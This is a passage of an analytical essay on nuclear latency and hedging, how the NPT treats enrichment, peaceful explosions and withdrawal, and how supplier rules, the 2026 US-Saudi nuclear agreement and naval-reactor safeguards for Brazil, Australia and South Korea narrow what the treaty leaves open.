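There are signs that weapons programmes sometimes come before energy programmes. Miller lists ten countries that had an energy programme while they were pursuing weapons, and five of them (France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan) began building power reactors only after the weapons programme had started. In their own statistical analysis, Whitlark and Mehta find that alliances, enduring rivalries and economic capacity drive states towards enrichment and reprocessing, and that energy needs generally do not. A dangerous neighbour could therefore lead a government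 to sign cooperation agreements, build a fuel-cycle plant and start work on a bomb, without any of these steps causing the next. Fuhrmann's finding that aid matters most when states are under threat fits this explanation as well as it fits his own. Miller's one-year gap doesn't fully solve the problem, since a government may want a weapon for years before it does anything that Way would count as pursuit.

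Selection could also make nuclear power look safer than it is, if suppliers refused reactors to the countries they most suspected of wanting weapons. Miller knows of attempts to stop Libya and Iran from building power reactors. Only the Libyan one succeeded, and both countries had already started on weapons. Governments that choose nuclear power may also be less interested in weapons already, or easier to pressure. Miller finds little sign that they are generally easier to pressure. They traded less openly than other countries and were less likely to receive American aid, although they were more likely to have a nuclear-armed ally. He concedes that he cannot rule these explanations out, because nobody can assign reactors to countries at random.

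### Why many states stop short

Miller thinks that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier but politically harder to build, and that the two effects roughly cancel out. The political difficulty comes from foreign attention and dependence on foreign suppliers.

Sweden is Miller's best example of dependence on a foreign supplier. When Swedish planners created a nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s, they intended it to help lay the foundation for weapons, with plutonium as a by-product of electricity. By the early 1960s, their reactors relied on American heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, and military use would have violated the spirit of Sweden's agreement with Washington. They would also have needed a reprocessing plant, which their small power programme could not justify economically until 1975. In 1963, officials concluded that reactors using ordinary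 water made more financial sense. These needed enriched uranium from the United States, which did not want Sweden to have a weapon and attached inspections to the supply. Washington kept the price low to encourage countries to choose such reactors. Miller considers this dependence a significant reason for Sweden's restraint, though not the only one.

At a 1977 meeting on American demands over Taiwan's nuclear programme, most of the officials present said that Taiwan had to accept the demands because nuclear power would soon provide half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Taiwan and South Korea both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. The United States had also threatened to withdraw military protection and aid, so it is hard to say how much the fuel alone mattered. Miller calls countries like these easy cases for his argument, since friends of the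 United States were the most likely to give in.

His evidence on foreign attention supports his argument less than it first appears to. American intelligence agencies underestimated about half the weapons programmes they assessed in countries without power reactors, and only about 15 per cent in countries with them. But nearly half of the assessments for countries with reactors were overestimates. Overall accuracy was therefore similar, at about 37 per cent of assessments with an energy programme and 33 per cent without. Power reactors seem to have made analysts more suspicious without making them much better informed, which fits Levite's complaint about alarmist estimates. The sample also includes only assessments declassified by the US government, which may have withheld its worst mistakes.

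Suspicion of reactors can also lead analysts to neglect states without them. In 1983 the Central Intelligence Agency found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and judged that Iraq would need a foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor, to have a weapons capability by the 1990s. Iraq then acquired enrichment technology largely without outsiders' knowledge. Miller thinks it was probably only a few years from a rudimentary weapon when the 1991 Gulf War led to the dismantling of its programme. A state that wants secrecy may do better without nuclear power, because a small centrifuge plant needs no reactor and gives off few detectable signs.

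Other states prefer to keep the option open without using it. The political scientist Vipin Narang calls these states hedgers and divides them into three kinds. A technical hedger builds up the capability without an urgent reason to want a weapon. An insurance hedger wants to be able to build one if a threat grows or an ally withdraws its protection. A hard hedger goes further towards a weapon, but its leaders have not agreed to complete one. According to Miller, Narang thinks hedging appeals to governments partly because it spares them sanctions, the cost of an arsenal and the risk that their rivals will arm in response.

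### What latency does for a state without a bomb

A state that keeps the weapons option open can use its nuclear plants as leverage before it builds a bomb. Whitlark and Mehta cite West Germany, which used its latent capability to bargain hard with the United States over the terms for forgoing nuclear weapons. An ally's threat to build a bomb is more credible if it can already make the fissile material. The same is true of a threat against an enemy, and a state with strong conventional forces may have the most to lose if a weaker rival acquires nuclear weapons.

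A threat to build nuclear weapons works only if the state can also credibly promise to stop. Tristan Volpe, who studies the use of latency in bargaining, argues that this promise becomes harder to believe as a programme advances. A state with very little technology cannot make a convincing threat, while one close to a weapon has trouble convincing others that it will go no further.

States have also tried to use latency to deter attacks. In March 1977 a senior Yugoslav commander, General Ivan Kukoč, warned that Yugoslavia would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it, and said it was up to other countries whether it had to. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the first chapter of Fuhrmann's book *Influence without Arms*, opens with this episode and names three ways the strategy can work. An attacker may fear that attacking will push the victim into building a bomb (proliferation),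 that the victim will finish one during a long war and use it (delayed attack), or that the victim secretly has one already (doubt).

Fuhrmann takes a position between scholars who dismiss latent deterrence and those who consider it an effective substitute for an arsenal. He thinks it can make a state safer in some conditions and cause instability in others. Whitlark and Mehta are more doubtful, and their research suggests that people overstate the deterrent value of latency. They also cite Narang's argument that even having nuclear weapons does not automatically deter attack, because a state also needs a suitable plan and forces for using them. If that is right, a state with only an enrichment plant is far from being able to deter attack.

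Latency can also provoke an attack. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) found that states are more likely to strike a nuclear programme when they believe its owner might use nuclear weapons or otherwise behave aggressively, and that they will accept substantial harm to their other interests to do so. Civil status offers little protection. In the introduction to *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann notes that many of the targeted programmes he studied were "peaceful" ones under IAEA safeguards.

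In 2019 Whitlark and Mehta thought other states might copy Iran, because sanctions had arguably harmed it less than attacks on nuclear facilities had harmed Iraq and Syria. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025, so that comparison no longer holds. Iran's advanced enrichment programme did not protect it, but this doesn't refute latent deterrence in general. In Fuhrmann's theory, latent deterrence works only if the other side believes it can avoid the threatened harm by not attacking. A government that expects Iran to build a bomb anyway doesn't believe this, so it has less reason to hold back.

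The statistical studies cannot yet show what the strikes on Iran mean for latency, because their data end too early. Fuhrmann's data on agreements and Miller's main sample end in 2000, and the latency dataset ends in 2012. In 2026, Levite and Dalton reported South Korean calls for latency, which suggest that the strikes have not made latency unpopular everywhere. But South Korea is an American ally and may reasonably expect to be treated differently from Iran.

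### Which technology, in whose hands, under what threat

The evidence is strongest against spreading enrichment and reprocessing technology. Kroenig's results suggest that states that import it are more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Miller could not reliably detect any added risk from power stations that run on imported fuel. The risk from training and research cooperation is harder to judge, because Fuhrmann's result may reflect recipients' existing interest in weapons.

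Dependence on foreign suppliers restrains a government only if the suppliers are prepared to use that dependence as leverage. France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all had nuclear energy programmes when they acquired weapons. France faced no American sanctions. South Africa's leaders expected sanctions to continue whatever they did about the bomb, because foreign governments were also punishing apartheid. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s and then waived them when it had other priorities.

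American suppliers also have much less to withhold than they once did. Miller cites a 2017 count showing that American companies had won only four export sales among the 60 reactors then under construction worldwide, and he says Russia dominates the market. He thinks Washington could instead use trade, finance and security commitments, as it did to bring Iran to the 2015 deal, but he does not consider this guaranteed. His finding that nuclear power adds little risk comes from a period when the main supplier was also the country keenest to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, so it may not hold for countries that buy from a less demanding supplier.

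The threat a state faces probably matters more than its electricity supply. Fuhrmann found that the link between aid and weapons was strongest in threatened states, and Whitlark and Mehta found that security concerns also drive states to pursue latency. A protective ally can weaken the motive, as one probably did in Taiwan and South Korea. The most worrying case is a state that has its own enrichment or reprocessing plant and a dangerous enemy, but no ally it trusts and no supplier willing to cut it off.

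## Where does peaceful use end under the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

The NPT does not define "peaceful purposes". Its parties accept that a power station is peaceful and a bomb is not, but they have argued since the 1960s about the activities in between. The hardest case is a state that builds an enrichment plant partly so that it could make a bomb later.

### What the articles cover

Article II forbids non-nuclear-weapon states from manufacturing or acquiring nuclear explosives. It does not mention fissile material, enrichment, reprocessing or missiles, and it does not define when manufacture begins.

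Article III applies safeguards to material "in all peaceful nuclear activities", which leaves room for a use that is neither peaceful nor explosive. Carlson therefore finds three categories in the treaty:

- Nuclear explosives, which non-nuclear-weapon states may not make or acquire.
- Military uses that involve no explosion, such as submarine reactors, which the treaty does not mention and so does not prohibit.
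- Peaceful uses, which seem to be everything else.

The phrase behind the second category came up in a separate argument over what safeguards should apply to. According to a US State Department account of the negotiations, Soviet diplomats wanted them to apply to "activities", because inspectors visited plants as well as checking material. William Foster, the chief American negotiator, replied that bombs are made of material, and suggested wording that included both "material" and "activities".

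The first paragraph of Article IV protects a right to nuclear energy, although the article is usually described as granting one. It provides that nothing in the treaty "shall be interpreted as affecting" the parties' inalienable right. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980), a history by a member of the Egyptian delegation, quotes a delegate who considered the right inherent in national sovereignty. On that view, an activity outside Article IV loses the article's protection but does not become illegal. For example, no article forbids a submarine reactor, even though its use is not peaceful. Anyone who claims that hedging is unlawful must show that it breaches Article II or III.

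Article IV also promises the "fullest possible exchange" of technology, but this commits parties to less than the phrase suggests. Shaker reports that Glenn Seaborg, then chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told senators that parties would have to co-operate only as far as they were in a position to do so. Few suppliers have ever accepted an obligation to provide enrichment plants.

### The peaceful nuclear explosion

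In the 1960s some engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals or release natural gas. The same devices could also destroy a city. Article II therefore covers "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons, so a non-nuclear-weapon state may not build one for any purpose. Brazil tried twice to amend Article IV to include a right to develop nuclear explosives for civil use, and failed both times.

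As compensation, Article V promised non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, such as excavation, without control of the devices. Nuclear-weapon states would provide these benefits under international observation and charge as little as possible for the devices, excluding research and development costs. Shaker concludes that even the IAEA could help only with arrangements such as common standards, and could not own or detonate the devices.

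The Americans presented this as a serious offer. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Seventy-Eighth Meeting* (1968) shows Foster assuring Nigeria that Article IV also covered exchanging information about peaceful explosions. He added that American authors had already published more than 400 reports and articles on the subject.

India had refused to join the treaty, so Article II did not bind it. On 18 May 1974 it exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied on the assurance that India would use it only for peaceful purposes. By calling the test peaceful, India could claim to have kept its promise, although Canada understood the word differently. A member of the NPT could not have used this defence.

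Other governments mostly treated the test as a step towards a weapon. According to Robichaud in Asterisk, the Central Intelligence Agency soon predicted that ten more countries had the potential and incentives to follow, and exporters began to tighten their rules. The idea of peaceful explosions persisted for a time, and in 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty regulating their own. But nobody set up the international body that Article V called for, and the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, would prohibit all nuclear explosions.

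The NPT treats nuclear explosives and enrichment differently, though both have civil uses. It bans nuclear explosives for any purpose, so inspectors who find one need not ask about motives. It allows an enrichment plant if the purpose is peaceful, which means somebody has to judge the purpose. The negotiators could ban civil nuclear explosives because hardly anyone depended on them, but they could not have banned reactor fuel.

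### When does manufacture begin?

The Soviet Union's draft treaty of 24 September 1965 would have settled much of the later argument over where peaceful use ends. States without nuclear weapons would have promised not to "prepare for the manufacture" of them, alone or with others. The American draft, as amended in March 1966, mentioned preparation only in its ban on assistance, so a state could have prepared on its own. The final treaty does not mention preparation.

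In February 1966, Alva Myrdal, Sweden's delegate, compared the manufacture of nuclear weapons to a long ladder and asked which rung the treaty should block. She argued that a ban on the last step alone would come very late, but that a ban reaching down to laboratory research and politicians' early thoughts would be hard to check and most governments would find it intrusive. She wanted the ban to begin somewhere in the middle, but the negotiators never wrote such a point into the treaty.

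Two governments did say where they thought the line lay. In November 1967 Switzerland informed the American and Soviet co-chairmen that it did not regard enrichment or the extraction of plutonium as manufacture, provided that a state did them for civil purposes. Foster gave the American view to the Senate in 1968. He thought a comprehensive definition was impossible, but he offered some guidance, which specialists came to call the "Foster criteria" (an Arms Control Wonk (2008) post describes them as purpose criteria):

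- Evidence that the purpose of an activity was to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show a breach.
- Building an experimental prototype would count as manufacture, and so would making components that are useful only in a nuclear explosive.
- Enriching uranium or stockpiling fissile material would not in itself be a breach, if it was connected with a peaceful programme and under safeguards.
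- Safeguards would help to allay suspicion but would not settle whether an activity was lawful.

### Is hedging lawful?

Iran is the best-known defender of the permissive reading, under which a state that accepts safeguards may do whatever the treaty does not prohibit. *Obama's chance to set things straight on Nuclear Technology Rights* (Ford, 2009) describes Iran as claiming an absolute right to any nuclear technology on these terms. Ford (2025) writes that the Shah, who ruled before the Islamic Republic, also spoke loudly of Iran's nuclear "rights", and that his pursuit of enrichment worried American officials. Iran repeated the argument at the 2026 Review Conference, where, according to Iran Daily, its working papers invoked Article IV.

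American statements from 1968 support this reading. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Can the NPT survive the US war on Iran?* quotes Secretary of State Dean Rusk: "The treaty deals only with what is prohibited, not with what is permitted." The Dutch delegate, Henri Eschauzier, went further in May of that year. He argued, in a passage reproduced in course slides by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), that suppliers could not deny a state knowledge, materials or equipment until it was clearly established that the state would use them for explosives. The slides reduce the permissive position to three conditions: the activity is declared and non-explosive, it has a *conceivable* civil application, and international inspectors can check it. Almost any enrichment plant would meet the second condition.

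Carlson thinks this position was reasonable only while governments could count on safeguards to warn them in time. They no longer can if a large plant could produce material for a weapon within days. He argues that hedging is preparation for manufacture, that "manufacture" in Article II should include preparation, and that hedging is therefore not a peaceful purpose. If a state enriches or reprocesses without a clear civil need, or far beyond it, he sees good reason to treat the activity as a step in making weapons, even if it is under safeguards.

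The treaty's wording partly supports Carlson. Article IV requires both that the activity be for peaceful purposes and that it conform with Articles I and II. If "peaceful" meant only "not a breach of Articles I and II", the first condition would be redundant. But the word isn't redundant even without his interpretation, because it excludes submarine reactors from the protected right. And even if hedging is not peaceful, he still has to show that it is manufacture, when in ordinary English preparing to make something is different from making it.

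The drafting history is a more serious problem for Carlson's argument. The negotiators considered a ban on preparation and did not adopt it. Carlson regrets the omission but asks interpreters to read the treaty as if it included the ban. Shaker concludes instead that non-nuclear-weapon states may even seek help with activities that fall short of manufacture. Foster's remarks also make it difficult to argue that safeguarded enrichment is a breach in itself.

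Supporters of the restrictive reading also have evidence from the negotiations. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Actually, the NPT Doesn't Guarantee a Right to Make Nuclear Fuel* points out that British, Swedish and other diplomats objected to letting states make nuclear fuel, and were told that the matter would be dealt with later. It also reports that some countries tried and failed to have the treaty recognise a right to the "entire fuel cycle". But failed proposals on both sides prove little about either reading, and one of them, from Italy, partly succeeded. Italy wanted Article IV to protect a right to acquire fissile material and the equipment to use it. The negotiators left this out of the treaty, but a similar promise went into the preamble of the UN resolution commending it. The version presented to the UN General Assembly First Committee expressed the conviction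 that signatories would be able to acquire equipment for the "production of nuclear material for peaceful purposes".

Some of the treaty's omissions may also have been unintentional. Selezneva (2025), in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, shows that the argument over Articles I and II was mostly about American plans to share nuclear weapons with NATO allies, which held up the talks for almost three years. *Selected Key Documents from UK State Papers* notes how little attention the negotiators paid to Article IV. They probably never considered a state that would build an industrial enrichment plant and accept inspectors while keeping open the option of making weapons later.

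Governments have mostly behaved as if enrichment is lawful. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil have all enriched uranium, and other parties have generally not treated this as a breach of the NPT. In 1975 the treaty's first Review Conference declared that nothing in the treaty affected the inalienable right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. In *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty's Untapped Potential to Prevent Proliferation*, Henry Sokolski complains that most foreign ministries, including those of Iran and the United States, interpret Article IV in a way that leaves the treaty hardly worth supporting as a barrier to proliferation. Sokolski, who runs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, wants the ministries to change their minds, so he is conceding a point against his own case when he says that most of them hold this view.

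Iran's own history weakens its argument. The Security Council ordered it to suspend enrichment, and Iran defied the resolutions for nine years. The resolutions show that the right to peaceful use is not absolute, but they do not prove Carlson's reading of Article II, because the Council can restrict a state's activities for the sake of international security without deciding that the NPT forbids them. Iran's own test also includes safeguards, which Iran had broken by developing its programme in secret. The Arms Control Association's *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* notes that although Article III bars inspectors from hampering peaceful programmes, it does not shield a state from penalties for non-compliance.

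Foster's reading, which falls between the other two, is probably the best. By Carlson's definition, a hedger does at least some weaponisation work. If that includes making parts useful only in a nuclear explosive, the state has breached Article II long before it assembles a bomb. A state that only builds an enrichment plant it does not need, and keeps it under safeguards, is harder to condemn. Foster asked whether an activity's purpose was to acquire an explosive, but a hedger wants the ability to acquire one, and its leaders may hope never to use that ability. Carlson treats these purposes as equivalent, but neither Foster's remarks nor the treaty clearly supports him.

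### Carlson's criteria for a peaceful programme

Both Foster's test and Article IV depend on a programme's purpose, so outsiders need a way to infer it. Carlson offers nine signs, any one of which he would treat as a warning that a programme may not be peaceful. He would treat a combination as grounds for serious concern. He writes that Iran, as of 2015, would fail on all nine.

Japan is a harder case. The table applies Carlson's criteria to it, using the figures on its plutonium given earlier.

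| Warning sign | Japan |
|---|---|
| Enrichment or reprocessing out of proportion to the power programme | Yes. Rokkasho is due to separate up to 3.2 tonnes of plutonium a year, while reactors are due to use about 0.7 tonnes in fiscal 2026. |
| Stocks beyond civil needs | Yes. Japan holds about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium and used none in 2025. |
| Illicit procurement | No known sign. |
| Unusual facilities or operations | Arguable. Japan has an experimental fast reactor, but it has been idle since 2007. |
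| Poor safeguards record | No. The IAEA concluded in June 2026 that all of Japan's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. |
| Apparent weaponisation work | No known sign. |
| Missiles that could carry a nuclear weapon | Arguable. Its space rockets use related technology. |
| Region of tension, or another strategic motive | Yes, although the American alliance weakens the motive. |
| Military involvement in the civil programme | No known sign. |

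Japan shows three clear warning signs and two arguable ones. Under Carlson's rule, this combination is grounds for serious concern. The first sign is worse than it looks, because he thinks any new reprocessing project is difficult to justify until fast reactors are established, and Japan's only fast reactor is not running. Yet he does not accuse Japan of hedging, and few governments would.

Japan and Iran differ mainly in how they have behaved. Japan has a weak economic case and large stocks, but it has told inspectors about the stocks. Iran hid part of its programme and stopped applying the Additional Protocol, the voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Carlson sees no convincing reason for a state with nothing to hide to refuse the protocol. The signs that best separate the two countries are secrecy, black-market buying and weaponisation work, but a careful government can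 avoid or conceal these. Robichaud thinks Iran might already have succeeded if it had been patient and not started on weaponisation too soon.

A favourable judgement can also become outdated. Carlson suggests that the Security Council might use criteria like these to approve or forbid enrichment and reprocessing programmes in advance. He acknowledges that a state could be approved and then, years later, face a new enemy or begin weapons work. By then, it would be very hard to make the state close a working plant. He concludes that the only sure solution is to put enrichment and reprocessing under multinational control, which is close to what the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants proposed in 1946.

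### Withdrawal under Article X

A state willing to leave the treaty does not have to win the argument about Article IV. Article X allows a party to withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council and explain the events, but nobody else has to agree that they justify withdrawal.

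Even this wording was too strict for some governments. Nigeria's delegate feared that it might restrict national sovereignty. Foster told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that the first sentence came directly from the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which many states had already accepted. Italy wanted parties to be free to leave after 25 years without giving a reason. The negotiators kept the requirement to give a reason, but Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) still describes withdrawal as relatively easy.

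When the three months are over, Article II and the Article III duty to accept safeguards no longer bind the state. It has the same plants and stocks as before, but enriching uranium for a bomb no longer breaches the treaty. Other agreements may still restrict the state, as may the Security Council, which can act against a threat to peace whether or not a treaty has been broken. But Article X gives the Council no power to refuse a withdrawal.

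Three months' notice of withdrawal is a much less useful warning if a state already has an enrichment plant than if it still has to build one. By Carlson's two-day estimate for a plant of the size Iran wanted, the owner could have enough material for a weapon almost as soon as the notice period ended. It could also have spent years beforehand accumulating low-enriched uranium under safeguards. According to the Washington Institute, North Korea is the only member to have left the treaty to make a bomb, though Iran has threatened several times to withdraw.

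The dispute about hedging has its largest practical effect when a state might withdraw from the treaty. If Carlson's reading prevailed, other governments could call an unnecessary enrichment plant a breach while its owner was still a member and inspectors still had access. Under the permissive reading, they have no legal complaint at that stage, and may have none until the owner starts making a weapon or gives notice of withdrawal.

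## What happens when states are permitted enrichment or naval reactors?

The NPT lets members enrich uranium under safeguards and does not forbid them to run submarines on nuclear fuel. Few states can do either without foreign technology or material, so supplier governments can add conditions that the treaty lacks. A US agreement with Saudi Arabia and South Korea's plans for enrichment and submarines are now testing those conditions.

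### How suppliers narrow what the treaty leaves open

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, has 48 member states. Its non-binding guidelines discourage the transfer of enrichment and reprocessing technology. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), they have also specified since 2011 that suppliers should export this technology only to a state with an Additional Protocol in force. While a protocol is pending, a supplier may accept "appropriate safeguards agreements" that the IAEA's Board has approved, including a regional accounting system such as the one Argentina and Brazil share.

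The United States adds conditions of its own through "123 agreements", named after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that requires them. Winkie and Cohen (2026), in *Nuclear deal that would permit uranium enrichment by Saudi Arabia in limbo*, describe such an agreement as a baseline legal framework, because each transfer under it still needs a separate review. The Act sets nine criteria. For a partner without nuclear weapons, the main ones are:

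- The partner accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, and American supplies stay under safeguards permanently.
- It does not use the supplies for weapons or for any other military purpose.
- If it explodes a nuclear device or violates its safeguards agreement, the United States may demand the supplies back.
- It needs American consent to pass material on to another country, to enrich it or to reprocess it.

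The consent rights in the last item also cover material produced with American supplies. If a reactor burns American uranium, for example, its owner needs US permission to separate the plutonium in the spent fuel. The United States can give this permission in advance, as it did for Japan's reprocessing.

But consent rights do not cover material without an American connection. A partner could design its own centrifuges, feed them with uranium from elsewhere and still comply. The "gold standard" closes this gap by requiring the partner to give up enrichment and reprocessing. The United Arab Emirates accepted it in 2009. Members of Congress often use the term to include the Additional Protocol. The United States does not require the gold standard of every partner. Japan's agreement does not meet it, and neither does South Korea's, which contains a route to enrichment below 20 per cent.

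### The US-Saudi agreement

The Saudi energy minister signed a 30-year nuclear agreement with the United States on 22 July 2026, two days after his American counterpart. The agreement neither bans enrichment nor authorises it outright. The two governments would first carry out a two-year study of enrichment and conversion (turning uranium into the gas that centrifuges use). They could then agree in writing to allow enrichment of up to 5 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and a second study could lead to a limit of 20 per cent. Enriching uranium to either level takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

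According to Korea JoongAng Daily, an American company would build and run the plant if the study found it commercially viable, and if not, Saudi Arabia could not pursue enrichment for ten years, alone or with another country. The Arms Control Association did not find these provisions in the text sent to Congress and thinks they may be in two classified side letters. Andrea Stricker's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (FDD, 2026) likewise finds no terms in the agreement that would keep Saudi staff away from the technology. The administration has refused requests from senators of both parties to declassify the letters.

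Saudi Arabia has refused the Additional Protocol, so the United States negotiated a separate safeguards agreement. It would let IAEA inspectors visit sites used for the joint programme at 24 hours' notice, but would apparently give them no right to visit an undeclared site elsewhere. The IAEA's Board has to approve the agreement before nuclear cooperation can begin. Washington could therefore argue that the agreement is "appropriate" under the suppliers' guidelines. That would be a strained reading, since the guidelines make the exception for states that are moving towards adopting a protocol.

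On 23 July President Trump wrote that the deal was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. He also said that Saudi Arabia would not enrich uranium. The agreement contains neither condition. Saudi Arabia has long said it would join the accords only if Israel agreed to a clear path to Palestinian statehood.

In early December 2026 the agreement was still not in force. Senators Merkley and Markey had introduced a resolution against it on 15 October (Krakoff, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote* (3 December 2026) reported that aides expected a close vote within days. Both houses would have to pass the resolution, and Trump could veto it. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push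 last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) gives 13 December as the end of the review period, after which the two governments can bring the agreement into force by exchanging diplomatic letters. In *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), AGSI expected the exchange later that month. Trump could still hold back the letters to enforce his condition on Israel, and the Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have promised to seek restrictions.

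### Supplier control or a bad precedent?

Supporters of the agreement argue that it keeps the United States as Saudi Arabia's nuclear partner. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises exports and jobs, and claims the highest standards of non-proliferation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argues that without the agreement Saudi Arabia would build its programme with China or Russia. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has called the inspection provisions satisfactory. If the reported terms are accurate, Washington would also gain a limit that the NPT does not impose, because a negative study would bar Saudi Arabia from enriching for ten years, whereas the treaty lets it start enriching under safeguards at any time.

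The claim about China and Russia is plausible for reactors, since companies from both countries have bid to build Saudi Arabia's first two, but it is much weaker for enrichment. Stricker finds no public evidence that either country offered Saudi Arabia enrichment technology. Russia's state company also prefers to sell reactors with a lifetime supply of fuel, so it would lose business if its customers made their own.

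The civil case for enrichment is also weak. Saudi Arabia has no working power reactor and plans two large ones, far short of the 20 or so needed to make enrichment pay. On Carlson's figures, a plant sized for two reactors would still need roughly 300,000 separative work units a year, 60 times the capacity Iran kept under the 2015 deal. With the same starting stock, breakout time would fall from 12 months to about six days. American operators would hinder such a breakout only while they controlled the plant.

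Thomas Countryman, who led the American side in the 2013–15 negotiations with South Korea, objects mainly to the precedent. He told Korea JoongAng Daily that for 50 years 123 agreements had contained no exceptions, and that other suppliers would now make exceptions for their own friends. He overstates the consistency of American policy, given the agreements with Japan and South Korea, but those concern what the partners do with their own plants. The United States has never transferred enrichment or reprocessing technology to a state without nuclear weapons, even in a sealed plant.

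Countryman's argument is most persuasive in the Gulf. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the Emirates may revise their gold-standard agreement if a neighbour obtains more permissive terms from Washington. Iran has long refused restrictions that other non-nuclear-weapon states do not face, and can now point to Saudi Arabia, which has declined the Additional Protocol and may be allowed to enrich uranium anyway. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible" if Iran developed a bomb.

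On balance, Countryman has the better argument. Any benefit from American control depends on terms that may be in secret letters and on a plant that may never be built. Other governments can cite the agreement as a precedent as soon as it is in force, even if the study ends in a refusal.

### The naval exemption, step by step

Submarine reactors create a different problem. Their use is not peaceful, so Article III does not require safeguards on their fuel. The negotiators of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement therefore had to provide for material that moves from civil to military use without going into a bomb. They did so in paragraph 14, which works as follows:

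1. The state informs the IAEA of the planned activity. It must make clear that it has not promised to use this material only for peaceful purposes, and that it will not use it in an explosive while safeguards are suspended.
2. The state and the IAEA agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material.
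3. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.

The first step rules out much of the world's civil uranium. A country that has bought fuel under a 123 agreement with the United States has promised not to use it for any military purpose, so it would need a separate US agreement to use that fuel in a submarine.

In the second step, the IAEA's consent covers only timing, procedures and reporting. The agency does not approve the military activity and has no right to classified information about it. Paragraph 14 also leaves open where the military activity begins. On a narrow reading, safeguards stop when the fuel goes into the submarine's reactor. A state that favoured a broad reading might claim that making naval fuel is already military, and try to keep inspectors out of the fuel factory.

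Under a good arrangement, IAEA inspectors could measure the uranium before releasing it, continue to check the enrichment plant and civil stocks, and measure the fuel again when it returned. They might also seal the reactor unit and confirm at intervals that nobody had opened it. But they could not routinely measure the fuel in a submarine on patrol, and some naval reactors run for about three decades without refuelling. For most of that time, the IAEA would know how much uranium should be on board but could not confirm the amount directly.

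### Brazil, Australia and South Korea

No state had used paragraph 14 when Australia, Britain and the United States announced the AUKUS submarine partnership in 2021. South Korea has since begun the same process. The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) reports that Grossi told the IAEA's Board in September that Seoul had formally notified the agency that it intended to start consultations.

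| | Brazil | Australia | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned fuel | Low-enriched uranium | Weapons-grade uranium | Low-enriched uranium |
| Source of fuel | Its own enrichment plants | Britain and the United States, in sealed reactor units | Under discussion with the United States |
| Enrichment at home | Yes | No, and it has promised not to start | No, but it wants American agreement |
| Additional Protocol | No | Yes | Yes, since 2004 |
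| First formal step with the IAEA | Opened talks in 2022 | Asked to negotiate in 2023 | Gave notice in 2026 |

Australia will receive the most dangerous material but have the fewest means of misusing it. To make a weapon from the fuel, it would have to cut open a sealed reactor and process the fuel chemically, in facilities it does not have. The suppliers would notice if a submarine or its reactor went missing. China nevertheless objects that paragraph 14 was never meant to cover weapons-grade fuel supplied by nuclear-weapon states.

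Brazil's fuel is much less suitable for a weapon, but its programme is probably harder to verify. Brazil makes the fuel itself, so inspectors have to establish that all the uranium intended for submarines goes into them, and they have to do it without the wider access an Additional Protocol would give them. Brazil's safeguards agreement, which also involves Argentina and the two countries' joint accounting agency, does at least require "special procedures" for material used in submarines. Negotiators have to decide how much inspection those procedures will allow.

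South Korea is pursuing two separate nuclear requests. In the first, which is civil, it wants to enrich uranium for its 26 power reactors in plants that it owns and controls, and to reprocess their spent fuel. Its 2015 agreement with the United States allows enrichment below 20 per cent if a joint high-level commission agrees. Washington opposed the use of that option until November 2025, and officials from the two countries held working-level talks in June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, the talks do not involve transferring American enrichment technology.

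South Korea's second request concerns nuclear-powered, conventionally armed submarines. Trump approved the programme at a summit in October 2025, and the two governments later agreed to cooperate on ways to obtain the fuel. South Korea aims to launch the first submarine in the mid-2030s and deploy it later that decade. Since the civil agreement bars military use, permission to make fuel for power stations would not cover fuel for submarines.

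Requests for enrichment and for naval reactors are easy to mix up in practice. Kim (2026), in *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case for South Korean Uranium*, describes South Korea pursuing a low-enriched uranium programme to support its submarines. If one national plant supplied both power reactors and submarines, South Korea would have a power industry large enough to justify a very big plant, and a lawful route for some of the plant's product to leave normal safeguards. South Korea would then resemble Brazil, although inspectors would have better access.

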